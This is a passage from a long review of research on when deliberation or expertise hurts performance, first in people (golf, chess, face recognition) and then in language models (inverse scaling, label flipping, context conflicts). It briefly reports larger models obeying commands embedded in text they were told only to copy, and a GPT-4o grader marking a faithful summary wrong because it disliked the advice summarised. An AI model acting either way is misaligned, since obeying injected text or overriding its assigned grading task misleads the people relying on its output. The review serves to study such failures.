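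The golfers' putts stopped an average of 19.4 cm from the target when they monitored their swing, compared with 15.1 cm in the practice putts beforehand and 13.7 cm when they listened for tones. The difference between the last two distances could be due to chance, so the experiment shows that attending to the swing makes putting worse, but not that distraction improves it. Saying "stop" is also an odd way to monitor a swing, because the ball has already left the club by then, and a nervous golfer might monitor something more useful.

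In a second experiment, right-footed footballers dribbled a ball through a slalom course. Novices did better with either foot when they focused on their own movements. Experienced players did worse with the right foot when they did this, but better with the left, which they had practised less. The *Othello* result compared different people, but here the same players reacted in opposite ways depending on the foot, so the difference must have something to do with how well they had learned each movement.

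Beilock and colleagues attribute these results to how practice changes a skill. A beginner holds the steps in working memory and attends to them one at a time. With practice, the steps merge into a single routine that needs little attention. Attending to the routine breaks it back into separate steps, which is slower and allows errors each time one step ends and the next begins. Beginners don't have this problem because they have not yet formed an automatic routine. In later golf experiments, experts putted more accurately when they had at most three seconds for each putt than when they could take as long as they liked, while novices were more accurate without the time limit.

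### Putting a putt into words

Talking about a skill may make people worse at it even after they stop talking. In 2008 Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson asked 80 golfers to learn an unusual putt. The golfers then spent several minutes either describing what they had learned or doing an unrelated task before trying the putt again, according to The University Record's *Overthinking and motor skills*. Among the better golfers, those who had described the putt had significantly more trouble returning to their earlier standard. Describing it made no such difference to the weaker golfers.

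The golfers had finished their descriptions before they picked up the club again, so divided attention during the stroke cannot easily explain the result. Flegal and Anderson suggested that a verbal memory of the putt competes with the memory that guides the movement. However, their better golfers were only of intermediate skill, so the experiment is weak evidence about professionals, who may have spent years discussing their strokes with coaches.

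### When worry is the better explanation

Practice protects mental arithmetic from pressure, whereas in golf it makes the skill vulnerable to attention. Pressure lowers people's scores on difficult problems, which rely heavily on working memory, but only while the problems are fairly new to them. In one experiment, volunteers solved problems once, twice or 50 times before a high-pressure test, and pressure did not lower their scores on the problems they had practised most. Distraction explains this result better than attention to the skill does, because someone who remembers an answer no longer needs working memory to calculate it.

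DeCaro and colleagues tried to reconcile the two accounts by distinguishing two kinds of pressure. *Pressure in the spotlight*, a 2026 study of people doing several tasks at once, adopts their distinction between monitoring pressure, such as an audience or a camera, and outcome pressure, such as a prize for a good result. Monitoring pressure should draw attention to the skill, while outcome pressure should cause distracting worry. A real competition usually involves both. Explicit monitoring is not the settled explanation even for physical skills. According to *Facing the fear*, a 2024 review of pressure training for musicians, researchers increasingly proposed and investigated distraction theories over the previous decade.

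Choking is therefore weak evidence that thinking harms skilled people. The experiments that directly changed what people paid attention to are much better evidence, though they concern physical movements.

### Chess players do better with more time

A 2012 experiment by Moxley and colleagues suggests that thinking doesn't disrupt every kind of expertise, and that strong chess players mostly improve their first ideas by examining them. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) describes how players thought aloud for up to five minutes about each position, while a computer program rated the first move they mentioned and the move they finally chose. The final moves were better for both the stronger players (average rating 2194) and the weaker ones (1836), especially in difficult positions. The stronger players kept their first idea 73% of the time in easy positions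 and only 22% in difficult ones, so they seem to have changed their minds mainly where it was worth doing.

The experiment may not have captured pure intuition. *Intuition in chess* (2023) points out that players usually spend a couple of minutes getting to know a position before they propose a move, so their first move may already reflect some thought.

Vidulich and Tsang's own study avoids this problem by comparing real games that 20 grandmasters played in a normal tournament, with about three minutes per move, and in a blitz tournament, with about seven and a half seconds. A chess program found a better alternative to 20% of their moves in the slow games and 27% in the fast ones. The average loss per move, measured in pawns, rose from 0.20 to 0.38, and 18 of the 20 players did worse in blitz.

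In other chess data, slower moves are worse, but probably because players spend longer on decisions they find harder. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, analysed more than 215,000 moves by professional players and found that, within a game, the moves a player spent longer on were less likely to be the best ones. The pattern remained after they adjusted for several measures of difficulty, but they think it probably reflects how difficult a position seems to the player, which no chess program measures directly. Players with more time left on the clock made better moves. Russek and colleagues (2025) also found that players think for longer when further calculation is more useful, which would make little sense if thinking longer made their moves worse. Comparing a language model's long answers with its short ones can mislead in the same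 way unless the experimenter controls the length.

Extra time does not always help chess players. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) found that weaker players were more vulnerable to time pressure, while the very best players chose equally good moves with and without it. *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with 92 players, most of them less accomplished, and found their intuitive choices no worse than their deliberate ones. Both studies used only four positions, and none of these experiments gives good reason to think that players would do better by thinking less.

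### Describing a face

The second body of work does not depend on skill in this way. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) collected six kinds of task on which thinking in words had made people do worse, to try versions of them on language models. Researchers have tested one of these, face recognition, unusually thoroughly.

In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed volunteers a film of a bank robbery. Half then described the robber in writing while the others did an unrelated writing task, and everyone tried to pick him out of a line-up. Those who had described him were 25 percentage points less likely to choose the right man. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler called this verbal overshadowing. Words capture the small differences between faces poorly, so a description may displace a more accurate visual memory.

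Schooler noted that later studies tended to find smaller effects. In *Registered replication report*, Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) organised a much larger test with his help. Schooler (2014) thought any outcome would support an effect he had endorsed, either verbal overshadowing or its decline. Volunteers in 31 laboratories watched the original 44-second film, spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and their capitals, did a crossword for 20 minutes, and then looked at eight faces.

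One laboratory then noticed that the volunteers were describing the robber before the 20-minute break, when in the experiment the laboratories had meant to copy, they did so after it. Before anyone had analysed the results, the organisers decided to run the experiment again in the intended order, and 22 of the laboratories took part. The first version closely resembled another of the 1990 experiments, so the organisers ended up with two replications and a test of whether the timing of the description mattered.

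| When volunteers described the robber | Change in correct choices in 1990 | Laboratories in the replication | Average change in the replication | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the film, before the break | −22 points | 31 | −4.0 points | −7.2 to −0.9 |
| After the break, straight before the line-up | −25 points | 22 | −16.3 points | −20.5 to −12.1 |

When witnesses described the suspect immediately before the line-up, all 22 laboratories found that doing so harmed identification. When they gave the description right after the crime and the line-up came later, no single laboratory's result was clearly different from zero, and a small effect emerged only when the researchers combined the results. It is unclear from these experiments whether the delay before the description or the delay after it matters. This is important to the police because witnesses rarely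 describe a suspect immediately after a crime, and they rarely go straight from a description to a line-up either.

The replications also leave some doubt about whether describing a face damages people's memory of it. When people who had described the robber made an error, they more often said he was not in the line-up, while the others more often picked an innocent man. This suggests that describing a face may make people more cautious instead. Since the robber was in every line-up, caution could only lower their scores. A line-up without him would help to separate the two explanations.

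### Patterns that are hard to put into words

Another of the six tasks uses an artificial grammar, a set of hidden rules for putting letters in order. The grammar works like a map of points joined by arrows, each labelled with a letter, so that any route from start to finish spells a valid string. After studying some valid strings, people can tell new valid strings from invalid ones better than chance, but they cannot explain how. In 1976 Arthur Reber found that people did worse if he told them to look for the rules. Marte Fallshore and Schooler reported similar harm in 1993 when people had to put their thinking into words. In both cases, searching for an easily stated rule may displace a feeling for which letters tend to go together. The effect is less reliable than the one for faces, since Liu and colleagues note that only some studies find harm from instructions to look for rules.

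Explaining can cause a related problem with categories. Suppose someone has to learn which of ten invented vehicles belong in cold countries, and eight fit a simple rule about colour while two break it. Someone who tries to explain each case tends to look for a broad pattern. This usually helps, which is why teachers ask students to explain their answers. But in a 2013 study by Joseph Williams, Tania Lombrozo and Bob Rehder, people who had to explain categories with exceptions learned them more slowly and made more errors, because explaining drew their attention away from individual cases. The exceptions were in front of them throughout, so this failure resembles overreliance on priors, except that people form the misleading expectation during the task rather than before it.

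### Contradictions and tilted glasses

Explaining a contradiction can also make it harder to notice. Suppose someone says that everyone leaves the building whenever the alarm rings, and then that the alarm rang this morning and nobody left. The two statements cannot both be true. But someone who has to explain what happened may decide that people thought it was a drill, and then the story seems to make sense. In 2012 Sangeet Khemlani and Philip Johnson-Laird found that people who produced such explanations were less likely to notice inconsistencies.

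In ordinary conversation this is often reasonable, because people rarely mean "everyone" or "whenever" literally. It is a mistake only when the question is what strictly follows from the words. Liu and colleagues point out that most people in such experiments have no training in formal logic. Training would probably reduce the error, so expertise is unlikely to be its cause.

In the glasses task, people judge which of two glasses must tilt further before the water in them reaches the rim. The glasses are equally tall and filled to the same level, but one is wider. The narrow glass must tilt further, because at any given tilt the water rises less up its side. In 1999 Daniel Schwartz and Tamara Black found that people judged this more accurately when they imagined tilting the glasses than when they reasoned about it in words. This is evidence that some ways of thinking suit a problem better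 than others, but not that less thinking would be better, since imagining the movement also takes effort.

### Choosing a flat

The most famous of the six claims has done worst in replications. In 2004 the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis showed people a long list of facts about several flats, then either gave them time to think or distracted them with an unrelated task. In some of his experiments, the distracted people chose better. He and Loran Nordgren later proposed that the unconscious mind can handle far more information than conscious thought, so careful deliberation displaces a more powerful process.

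In six experiments by supporters of the theory, with 322 people in total, 62% chose the best option after a distraction, compared with 31% after deliberation. But *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making* (Acker, 2008) reviewed 17 experiments and found little evidence that distraction helped. Supporters replied in 2011 with a larger review, which found a small average benefit and suggested that it appeared only under certain conditions. These included details as minor as whether the distraction was a word search or an anagram. *The unconscious thought advantage* (Nieuwenstein and van Rijn, 2012) then tested for the effect under the recommended conditions and did not find it.

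Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (*On making the right choice*, 2015) repeated one of these experiments with 399 students. Each student saw 48 facts, one at a time, about four flats or four cars. The best option had nine good features out of twelve, two others had six, and the worst had three. Every student made one choice after deliberation and another after a three-minute word search. They chose the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberation and 61.9% of the time after the word search, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Longer deliberation made no clear difference either. Students who had to think for three minutes chose the best option 59.4% of the time, and those who could stop when they liked, and took 23 seconds on average, chose it 56.9% of the time.

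The researchers also combined 61 results from published experiments, including their own. Only 12 showed a statistically significant benefit from distraction, all in relatively small studies, and four showed a significant benefit from deliberation. The average benefit from distraction was small (0.15 standard deviations), and it fell to almost nothing (0.02) when the researchers corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) found that distraction did not significantly improve the accuracy of medical decisions by expert or novice clinicians.

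Even if the effect were real, it might not support Dijksterhuis's theory. During the thinking period, the students could see only the names and pictures of the options. They had to deliberate from memory about 48 facts that had each appeared for two and a half seconds, whereas someone choosing a real flat can check details such as the rent again.

### Which harms depend on expertise

The two most secure results are that skilled players perform worse when they attend to a well-practised movement, and that people recognise a face less often when they describe it immediately before a line-up. The results on grammars and exceptions are plausible but less certain. Only the harm to movement clearly depends on skill, because attending to the movement helped novices, and even experienced footballers when they used their weaker foot. Verbal overshadowing, the effect on face recognition, needs no special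 training, but it may depend on everyday expertise, since researchers think it is weaker for faces of another race, which most people have less practice recognising.

Some studies of judgement also find that intuition becomes more useful with experience. *When should I trust my gut?* (2012) tested people on basketball and on telling real designer handbags from fakes. In both cases, intuition did better relative to analysis among people who knew more. This could be because analysis harms experts, or only because their intuitions are better.

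However, the people most vulnerable are sometimes those with intermediate expertise. In experiments on judging art, they did better by intuition than after deliberation, while deliberation made no difference to novices or experts. The golfers harmed by describing a putt were also of intermediate skill. This may be because people learn to do or perceive something before they learn to describe it well. Novices have little skill for a bad description to displace, and experts can often give a good one. If so, putting thoughts into words is most likely to harm people who can do or perceive something better than they can describe it.

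## Comparisons of weaker and stronger language models

The experiments on people either compared players, golfers or students of different skill, or changed the conditions for the same person. Researchers can use the first design to look for similar failures in language models, by giving one task to a series of models of increasing size or capability and plotting the scores. Scores usually rise along the series. If they fall, the task shows inverse scaling, and the error may pass the persistence test from the first section.

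This design should suit models better than it suits people, because a company can train three models on the same text by the same method and change only the number of parameters. Few published comparisons isolate size this well, because successive models usually also differ in data and post-training, and companies often keep the sizes secret.

If models behaved like the chess players, a task that sets a familiar answer against the right one should get easier as models improve.

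### A contest for tasks that larger models do worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Entrants tested their tasks on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting a quirk of one model family. The largest models had used about 100,000 times as much computation in training as the smallest. Of the 99 entries, 11 won third prizes of $5,000 each. The organisers awarded no first or second prizes, largely because no task showed convincingly that the failure would matter in real use.

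One of the winners, Memo Trap, tests whether a model follows an instruction that conflicts with a memorised phrase. In one item, the model is told to write a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and is given the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". It gets the item right if it assigns a higher probability to "heavy" than to "fonder", so guessing would score 50%. In most model families, accuracy fell steadily as the models grew. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, scored below 50% and below every GPT-3 model.

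McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winning tasks by four suggested causes.

- *Strong priors.* The model favours text it has memorised over what the prompt says. Besides Memo Trap, this group includes Redefine, in which the prompt might say that π now means 462 and ask for its first digit, and Resisting Correction, in which the model has to copy a sentence without fixing its spelling mistake.
- *Unwanted imitation.* The training text contains people's errors, and a better predictor of text reproduces them better. The one example is a task on logical deduction that people often get wrong.
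- *A distractor task.* The question resembles an easier one, and the model answers that instead. Asked whether a beagle is *not* a type of dog or of pigeon, larger models tended to choose "dog".
- *Misleading examples.* The prompt contains correctly solved examples that happen to share an irrelevant pattern, and the model picks up the pattern.

These causes are hypotheses, which the organisers inferred mainly from the tasks and the curves. The evidence for imitation is especially thin. The right answer in the deduction task was always "yes", so a model that generally favoured "no" would score zero without having learned any human fallacy. Strong priors have more support, since the evidence comes from several different tasks. In a later example from programming, *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) describes Python programs whose first line swaps the names "print", which normally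 displays a value, and "len", which normally gives its length. Large models still wrote the two functions in their usual order, which was wrong after the swap.

These tasks are easy for people. In every winning task, paid contractors agreed with the intended answer on at least 98% of the items they checked, and in Memo Trap they agreed on all of them. This counts against treating the models' errors as counterparts of human ones, because the direction test requires people to err in the same way. However, the contractors could take their time and even look things up. People who skim a page do overlook misprints, so hurried readers might be a fairer comparison.

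### Curves that turn up again

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Accuracy still fell steadily as models got larger on only four of the tasks. On six it fell and then rose, and on one it rose throughout. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five of the tasks.

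| Task | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | 540 billion, with a worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 82.5 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | 71.4 |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | 98.1 |
| Questions with "not" | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | 89.0 |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | 97.1 |

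A trend across a few model sizes may not continue in larger models. On Hindsight Neglect, where the model must judge whether a bet was a good one, accuracy fell from 47% for the smallest model to 20% for the next smallest. Someone who tested only those two might have predicted that larger models would also do badly, but the largest scored 88%. On Prompt Injection, where the model must copy or capitalise sentences and ignore any commands inside them, performance improved at first, then worsened as models became good enough to follow the commands.

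Wei and colleagues tentatively explain the U shape by suggesting that the smallest models guess because they can do neither the real task nor the distractor. Medium-sized models can do the distractor and confidently give the wrong answer, while the largest can tell the two tasks apart. This resembles the finding that people of intermediate skill are sometimes the most vulnerable to overthinking, though the proposed mechanism differs. McKenzie and colleagues think the explanation fits distractor tasks and misleading examples well, but they are less sure that tasks involving strong priors will follow the same U shape. A larger model might learn when the prompt should take precedence, or its memory of the training text might grow stronger.

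When performance that fell with model size recovers in larger models, the recovery is often only partial. On Memo Trap, the largest PaLM model did better than the two mid-sized ones but still worse than random guessing.

The smallest model scored 54.6% on a task with two answer options, barely better than guessing, so it is a poor stand-in for a novice who is free of the expert's habits. The students who knew little about baseball, by contrast, solved more of the misleading word puzzles than the experts did. Redefine and Resisting Correction are better evidence, because the smallest model scored well above 50% on them and larger models scored lower.

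Even within the PaLM family, the models differed in training data as well as size. The smallest was trained on 40 billion tokens and the other three on 780 billion, so the first step in each row changes both. Almost all of the fall on Memo Trap happens in that step. Redefine keeps falling among the three models with the same training data, from 64.7% to 44.1%, so it is the clearest case in the table of larger size itself lowering performance.

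The last column suggests that the largest model had most of the abilities it needed. Before each question, the researchers added one example with its reasoning written out, and the model reasoned in the same way before answering. They scored these answers by a different method, so the columns are not strictly comparable, but the change in scoring does not easily explain gains of 40 points or more on two of the tasks. For Redefine, one example without any reasoning was enough to bring all four models to similar scores, between 64% and 70%.

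### When larger models give up their priors more easily

An experiment with flipped labels had the opposite result from Memo Trap. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gave models a set of labelled examples and then a new case to label. In one task, the examples were film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", and the researchers swapped the labels so that every enthusiastic review was marked "negative". A model that learns from the examples should swap its own answers too. The researchers still scored answers against the true labels, so a low score meant that the model had set its prior aside.

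Large models often changed their answers when the labels were swapped, while small models hardly did. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% across six tasks with normal labels and 22.5% with every label swapped. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to about the level of guessing, because its priors no longer helped it and it had not learned the new rule.

The three larger PaLM models were also tested in this experiment, so the same family became worse at using a new meaning for π as it grew, but better at using a new meaning for "negative". The amount of evidence in the prompt may explain the difference. Redefine states the new meaning in a single sentence, while the label experiment gave the model 16 examples of each label, all consistent. A larger model may hold stronger priors and also learn more from examples. If so, it would tend to follow its prior when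 the prompt contains little evidence and the examples when there are many. The effect of one example on Redefine fits this explanation, but some results don't. On Memo Trap, giving Anthropic's models more examples raised their scores at every size, but the larger models still did worse than the smaller ones.

Post-training matters as well as size. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out written instructions, made PaLM worse at following flipped labels. When every label was wrong, the original models' accuracy fell to 31%, while the tuned versions never followed the flipped labels more often than chance. McKenzie and colleagues saw something similar with Resisting Correction, where performance fell more steeply in models trained to follow instructions. It is odd that this training makes a model less likely to copy a sentence exactly when asked. One possible reason is that instruction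 tuning uses labels with their ordinary meanings, so the model gets more practice relying on those meanings.

Further training can restore a model's ability to follow flipped labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes models trained on tasks whose labels are arbitrary symbols, so that only the examples show what a label means. These models regained the ability even though their training included no flipped labels. Rigidity in human experts is harder to remove.

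Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the test on newer models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters labelled over 90% of film reviews correctly when it had no examples, but after eight flipped examples it gave the flipped label to about half of them. Krishna Kumar concludes that examples in a prompt cannot override what small models have learned about a label, which seems too strong. One flipped example lowered the model's accuracy on these reviews by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so accuracy was still falling when the experiment stopped, at a quarter of the number of examples that Lu and colleagues used. By then the model was already giving the flipped label about as often as the largest GPT-3, which is about twenty times its size.

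### When a document contradicts what the model knows

The prize's clearest result about priors held up in later models. *Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) tested an extended form of Redefine in which the prompt gave new values to physical constants and units of measurement. Larger models did worse and were more confident in their wrong answers. Changing the wording of the prompt or the format of the answer affected the results but did not stop models from falling back on the values they had memorised. Many people now give a model a document and ask questions about it, and if the document contradicts what the model learned in training, the model must likewise favour one or the other.

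Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, found that models accepted new information much more readily. He asked five models 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and paired each question with a short false statement, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. In one version, the prompt contained only the statement and the question. In another, the model had already answered the question before the statement appeared. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

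| Model | Right answers with no statement | False answer, statement seen first | False answer after own reply, obscure facts | False answer after own reply, well-known facts | False answer when told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
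| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

In four of the five models, well-known facts were clearly harder to displace than obscure ones once the model had committed to an answer. Jeripity Venkata judged how well known a fact was by how many people looked up its subject on Wikipedia, a rough guide to how often it appears in training text. This finding is the closest one here to the baseball experiment, in which "home" came to mind more strongly for people who knew the game. The comparison is between facts within the same model, so differences in size or post-training cannot explain the result.

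But resisting the statement was usually sensible, since the statement was false. Llama's resistance mostly preserved correct answers. In a related version of the test, it gave way on 83% of the questions it had first answered wrongly and on 57% of those it had answered correctly.

The models that knew more were not more likely to keep their own answers. GPT-5.5 answered the most questions correctly, but DeepSeek V3, which answered the fewest correctly, adopted the false answer least often after giving its own. (About a quarter of DeepSeek's replies in that version gave neither answer.) The models differed more strikingly when the prompt told them to rely on their own knowledge. The three closed models nearly always did, while Llama and DeepSeek often did not. When the prompt said to rely only on the document, all five adopted its answer every time. The five models come from five different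 companies, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of scale.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) identified answers that each of six models gave consistently, then wrote passages that agreed with those answers, contradicted them plausibly or contradicted them absurdly. For example, a model might consistently answer that a boulder carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible contradiction would be that Mars's gravity made them, and an absurd one would be that a dance party did.

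GPT-5.2 was by far the most capable of the six models, and the others had 7 to 14 billion parameters. When told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate with absurd passages than with passages that matched its knowledge, the largest drop of any model. This resembles an expert's difficulty in setting aside what she knows. But when GPT-5.2 was told to ignore the passage and answer from memory, a plausible contradiction cut its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%, while an absurd one cut it only to 71.8%. Strong priors can explain why the model relied on its own knowledge when told to use the passage, but not why it abandoned that knowledge when told to answer from memory.

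The ranking of the six models is less certain than the drops. The questions were based on each model's own beliefs, so the models had different tests, and GPT-5.2 had the most questions. The absurd passages may also explain why these results differ from Jeripity Venkata's, in which a newer model from the same company followed the document every time. A false claim in that test, such as the wrong name for a film's director, was at least possible.

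Sun and colleagues also describe a case in which a model's stored knowledge interferes with a routine task. A document claimed that people can treat toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. A model summarised it faithfully, and GPT-4o had to check whether the summary matched the reference answer, which was that home treatment is possible. GPT-4o marked the summary wrong because the advice was dangerous. Most people would want a chatbot to object to such advice, but GPT-4o's task was to check an answer, much as the expert accountants' task was to apply a new tax rule. Developers increasingly use models to grade other models, so errors of this kind could go unnoticed.

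### Falling scores with other causes

Other recent studies report inverse scaling that has little to do with knowledge that is hard to set aside. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), for example, tested models on 100 claims about what would have happened if events had gone differently. The older GPT-4-Turbo correctly rejected 75% of the invalid claims, while GPT-5.2 rejected only 20%. But GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" to 92% of the questions, so it probably did worse because it hedged too much. Comparing two models from different years also cannot show whether size contributed to the difference.

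*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) found a more regular pattern in three model families, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3. Every beagle is a dog, so the statement that a pet is a dog cannot be less probable than the statement that it is a beagle. On two kinds of test built on this principle, the smallest model in each family was the most consistent. The least consistent was the largest model in two families and the second largest in the other. Larger models gave the broader statement less probability. These probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is rather than how firmly the model believes it, and the larger models may have been imitating how people write, since someone with a beagle will usually call it a beagle.

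Selection can also make a drop in performance look larger than it is. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) selected 115 benchmark problems on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. Small models averaged 66.1% on these problems and large models 41.5%. Selecting problems for this pattern guaranteed a gap, and part of it must be luck. The share of problems that showed the pattern is more informative. It ranged from 3.9% to 11.3% across benchmarks, so larger models did at least as well on the great majority of problems.

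*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined models that answer questions about pictures. It took cases in which a larger model had done worse than a smaller one from the same family, and retested both models with step-by-step reasoning. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, the larger model still did worse in 40 of 95 cases. On a test of university-level knowledge, it did worse in only 8 of 105 and better in 41. Some of the original cases would have disappeared on any retest, but chance alone does not obviously explain why a larger share disappeared on the knowledge test. In one example, the smallest model correctly answered that the traffic lights were red, while the largest, with 235 billion parameters, answered yellow.

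### Longer training can make a model fragile

Long-standing habits are often hard to change. A similar claim about language models would be that more pre-training makes them harder to teach afterwards. The title of a paper by Springer and colleagues seems to make this claim, but their explanation is different.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took saved copies of OLMo-1B from different points in its pre-training and gave each the same further training. Before that, the copies with more pre-training were always better. Afterwards, the copy that had seen 3 trillion tokens did about 3% worse at following instructions than the copy that had seen 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a test of science questions. Its overall results were at the level of a copy with half as much pre-training.

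To find out why, the researchers trained much smaller models and added random noise to their parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pre-training. Further training also changes the parameters, and such changes destroy more of a model's earlier ability if its pre-training was longer. In one experiment, the copies of OLMo-1B learned to answer questions about images. Those with more pre-training did better at the new task but forgot more of what they could do before.

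Unlike an entrenched expert, the model with more pre-training changes readily, and it loses other abilities as it does so. The result is therefore a poor counterpart of the Einstellung effect. It has also been found only in some models so far. The researchers did not see the decline in a version with 7 billion parameters pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, and they do not know whether it would appear there with more pre-training.

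### Prompts that help weaker models and hinder stronger ones

The closest match to the expertise reversal effect would be a prompt that helps weaker models, as the notes under Othello's speech help novice readers, but harms stronger ones. If the prompt only stopped helping stronger models, the reversal would not be full.

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, reported a "Prompting Inversion" on school mathematics problems. He compared three prompts. The first contained only the question, and the second also asked the model to think step by step. The third asked for step-by-step working too, but told the model that it was a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and had to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, without outside common sense. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

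| Prompt | GPT-4o mini (100 problems) | GPT-4o (100 problems) | GPT-5 (100 problems) | GPT-5 (1,317 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 86 | 88 | 97 | 94.00 |
| Step by step | 91 | 93 | 99 | 96.36 |
| Step by step with strict rules | 93 | 97 | 97 | 94.00 |

One problem shows how the rules could help. Someone invites 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. The answer is 12 bags. Without the rules, GPT-4o subtracted the absent guests and then multiplied by 0.75 as well, which gave nine. With GPT-5, the ban on common sense seems to have caused mistakes instead. In one problem, a phone is "two times older" than a one-year-old phone. GPT-5 took this to mean three years old, but the problem's author meant two.

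Whether the strict rules harmed GPT-5 depends on the comparison. They scored exactly the same as no advice, so adding them to a bare question would have made no difference on average. Adding them to the step-by-step request would have raised the number of errors from 48 to 79, a difference that is hard to attribute to luck. This harm is better established than the benefit to the weaker models, which on GPT-4o was four problems out of 100, though one might expect the reverse from the headline figures.

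Khan's explanation is less well supported than his scores. His count of GPT-5's error types is based on three errors the model made, and GPT-4o had correctly answered one of the problems he uses to show how the rules helped it before it was given them. He also tested one company's models on one kind of problem and ran each prompt once.

Worked examples are a more natural equivalent of a teaching aid, and in some of the contest tasks they did harm. Hindsight Neglect begins with ten correctly judged bets, in which the good bets all happen to win and the bad ones all happen to lose. The final question breaks this pattern, for instance with a bet that had a 94% chance of losing $50 but won $5. Small models guessed, and somewhat larger ones judged the bet good because it had won. These larger models could detect the pattern in the examples but not recognize that it was irrelevant. Still more capable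 models, GPT-4 and the largest PaLM model, mostly got such questions right. In another task, which adds "not" to questions, extra examples hurt the performance of only the larger Anthropic models. That is closer to a true reversal, though McKenzie and colleagues mention it only briefly.

Ordinary worked examples usually stop helping as models get stronger. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested models on two sets of mathematics problems, with and without solved examples. Every prompt asked the model to reason step by step. They first noticed a fault in common scoring software, which took the last number in a reply as the answer. Models without examples tended to put the answer in a box and sometimes wrote more after it, so the software marked correct answers wrong. Examples had seemed to help partly because they taught models to put the answer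 last.

After the researchers corrected the scoring, examples still clearly helped weak models, such as a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters, and older ones, such as Llama 2 with 7 billion. They did not help Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, except for the very weakest. Size alone did not explain the difference, since a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, less than a quarter the size of Llama 2, did best without examples. Better training had apparently supplied what the examples had provided, as a schema does for a learner.

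On the harder set of problems, Qwen2.5 scored slightly lower with examples than without them, for nearly every way of choosing the examples. Cheng and colleagues treat the examples as mostly useless to strong models rather than harmful. Examples with solutions written by more advanced models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, usually led to higher scores than the standard examples did, but seldom to higher scores than using no examples.

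The researchers then replaced half the words in the examples with "XXX" to see whether the models were using them at all. The largest Qwen2.5 model did as well as before or slightly better. Models of this kind seem to ignore examples they don't need, which the *Othello* experts apparently could not do with the notes. Ignoring a redundant example avoids the work of checking it, which may be why strong models stop benefiting from examples but aren't harmed much by them.

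## Tests that change one detail of a familiar problem

Testing the same model on both versions of a problem avoids the main weakness of comparisons between models. It is the closest that research on models comes to the chess experiments, in which the position of one bishop determined whether the familiar checkmate worked. A model that solves the original problem has the knowledge needed for it. If the model then gives the same answer to the changed problem, that knowledge probably led it to the wrong answer.

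The chess design also showed that players were able to find the shorter mate, because they found it once the familiar one no longer worked. Most paired tests of models show only that the model knows the familiar answer, so a model that fails the changed problem may be stuck on the old solution or may never have been capable of finding the new one.

### One line in a patient's history

In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. One pair describes a 22-year-old smoker with sudden, stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat, low blood oxygen and a family history of collapsed lung. In the original version, he has had a collapsed lung before, and the correct diagnosis is another one. In the changed version, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein, and the correct diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism, a clot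 blocking an artery in the lung. A model given both versions diagnosed a collapsed lung each time.

The researchers made the pairs in four steps.

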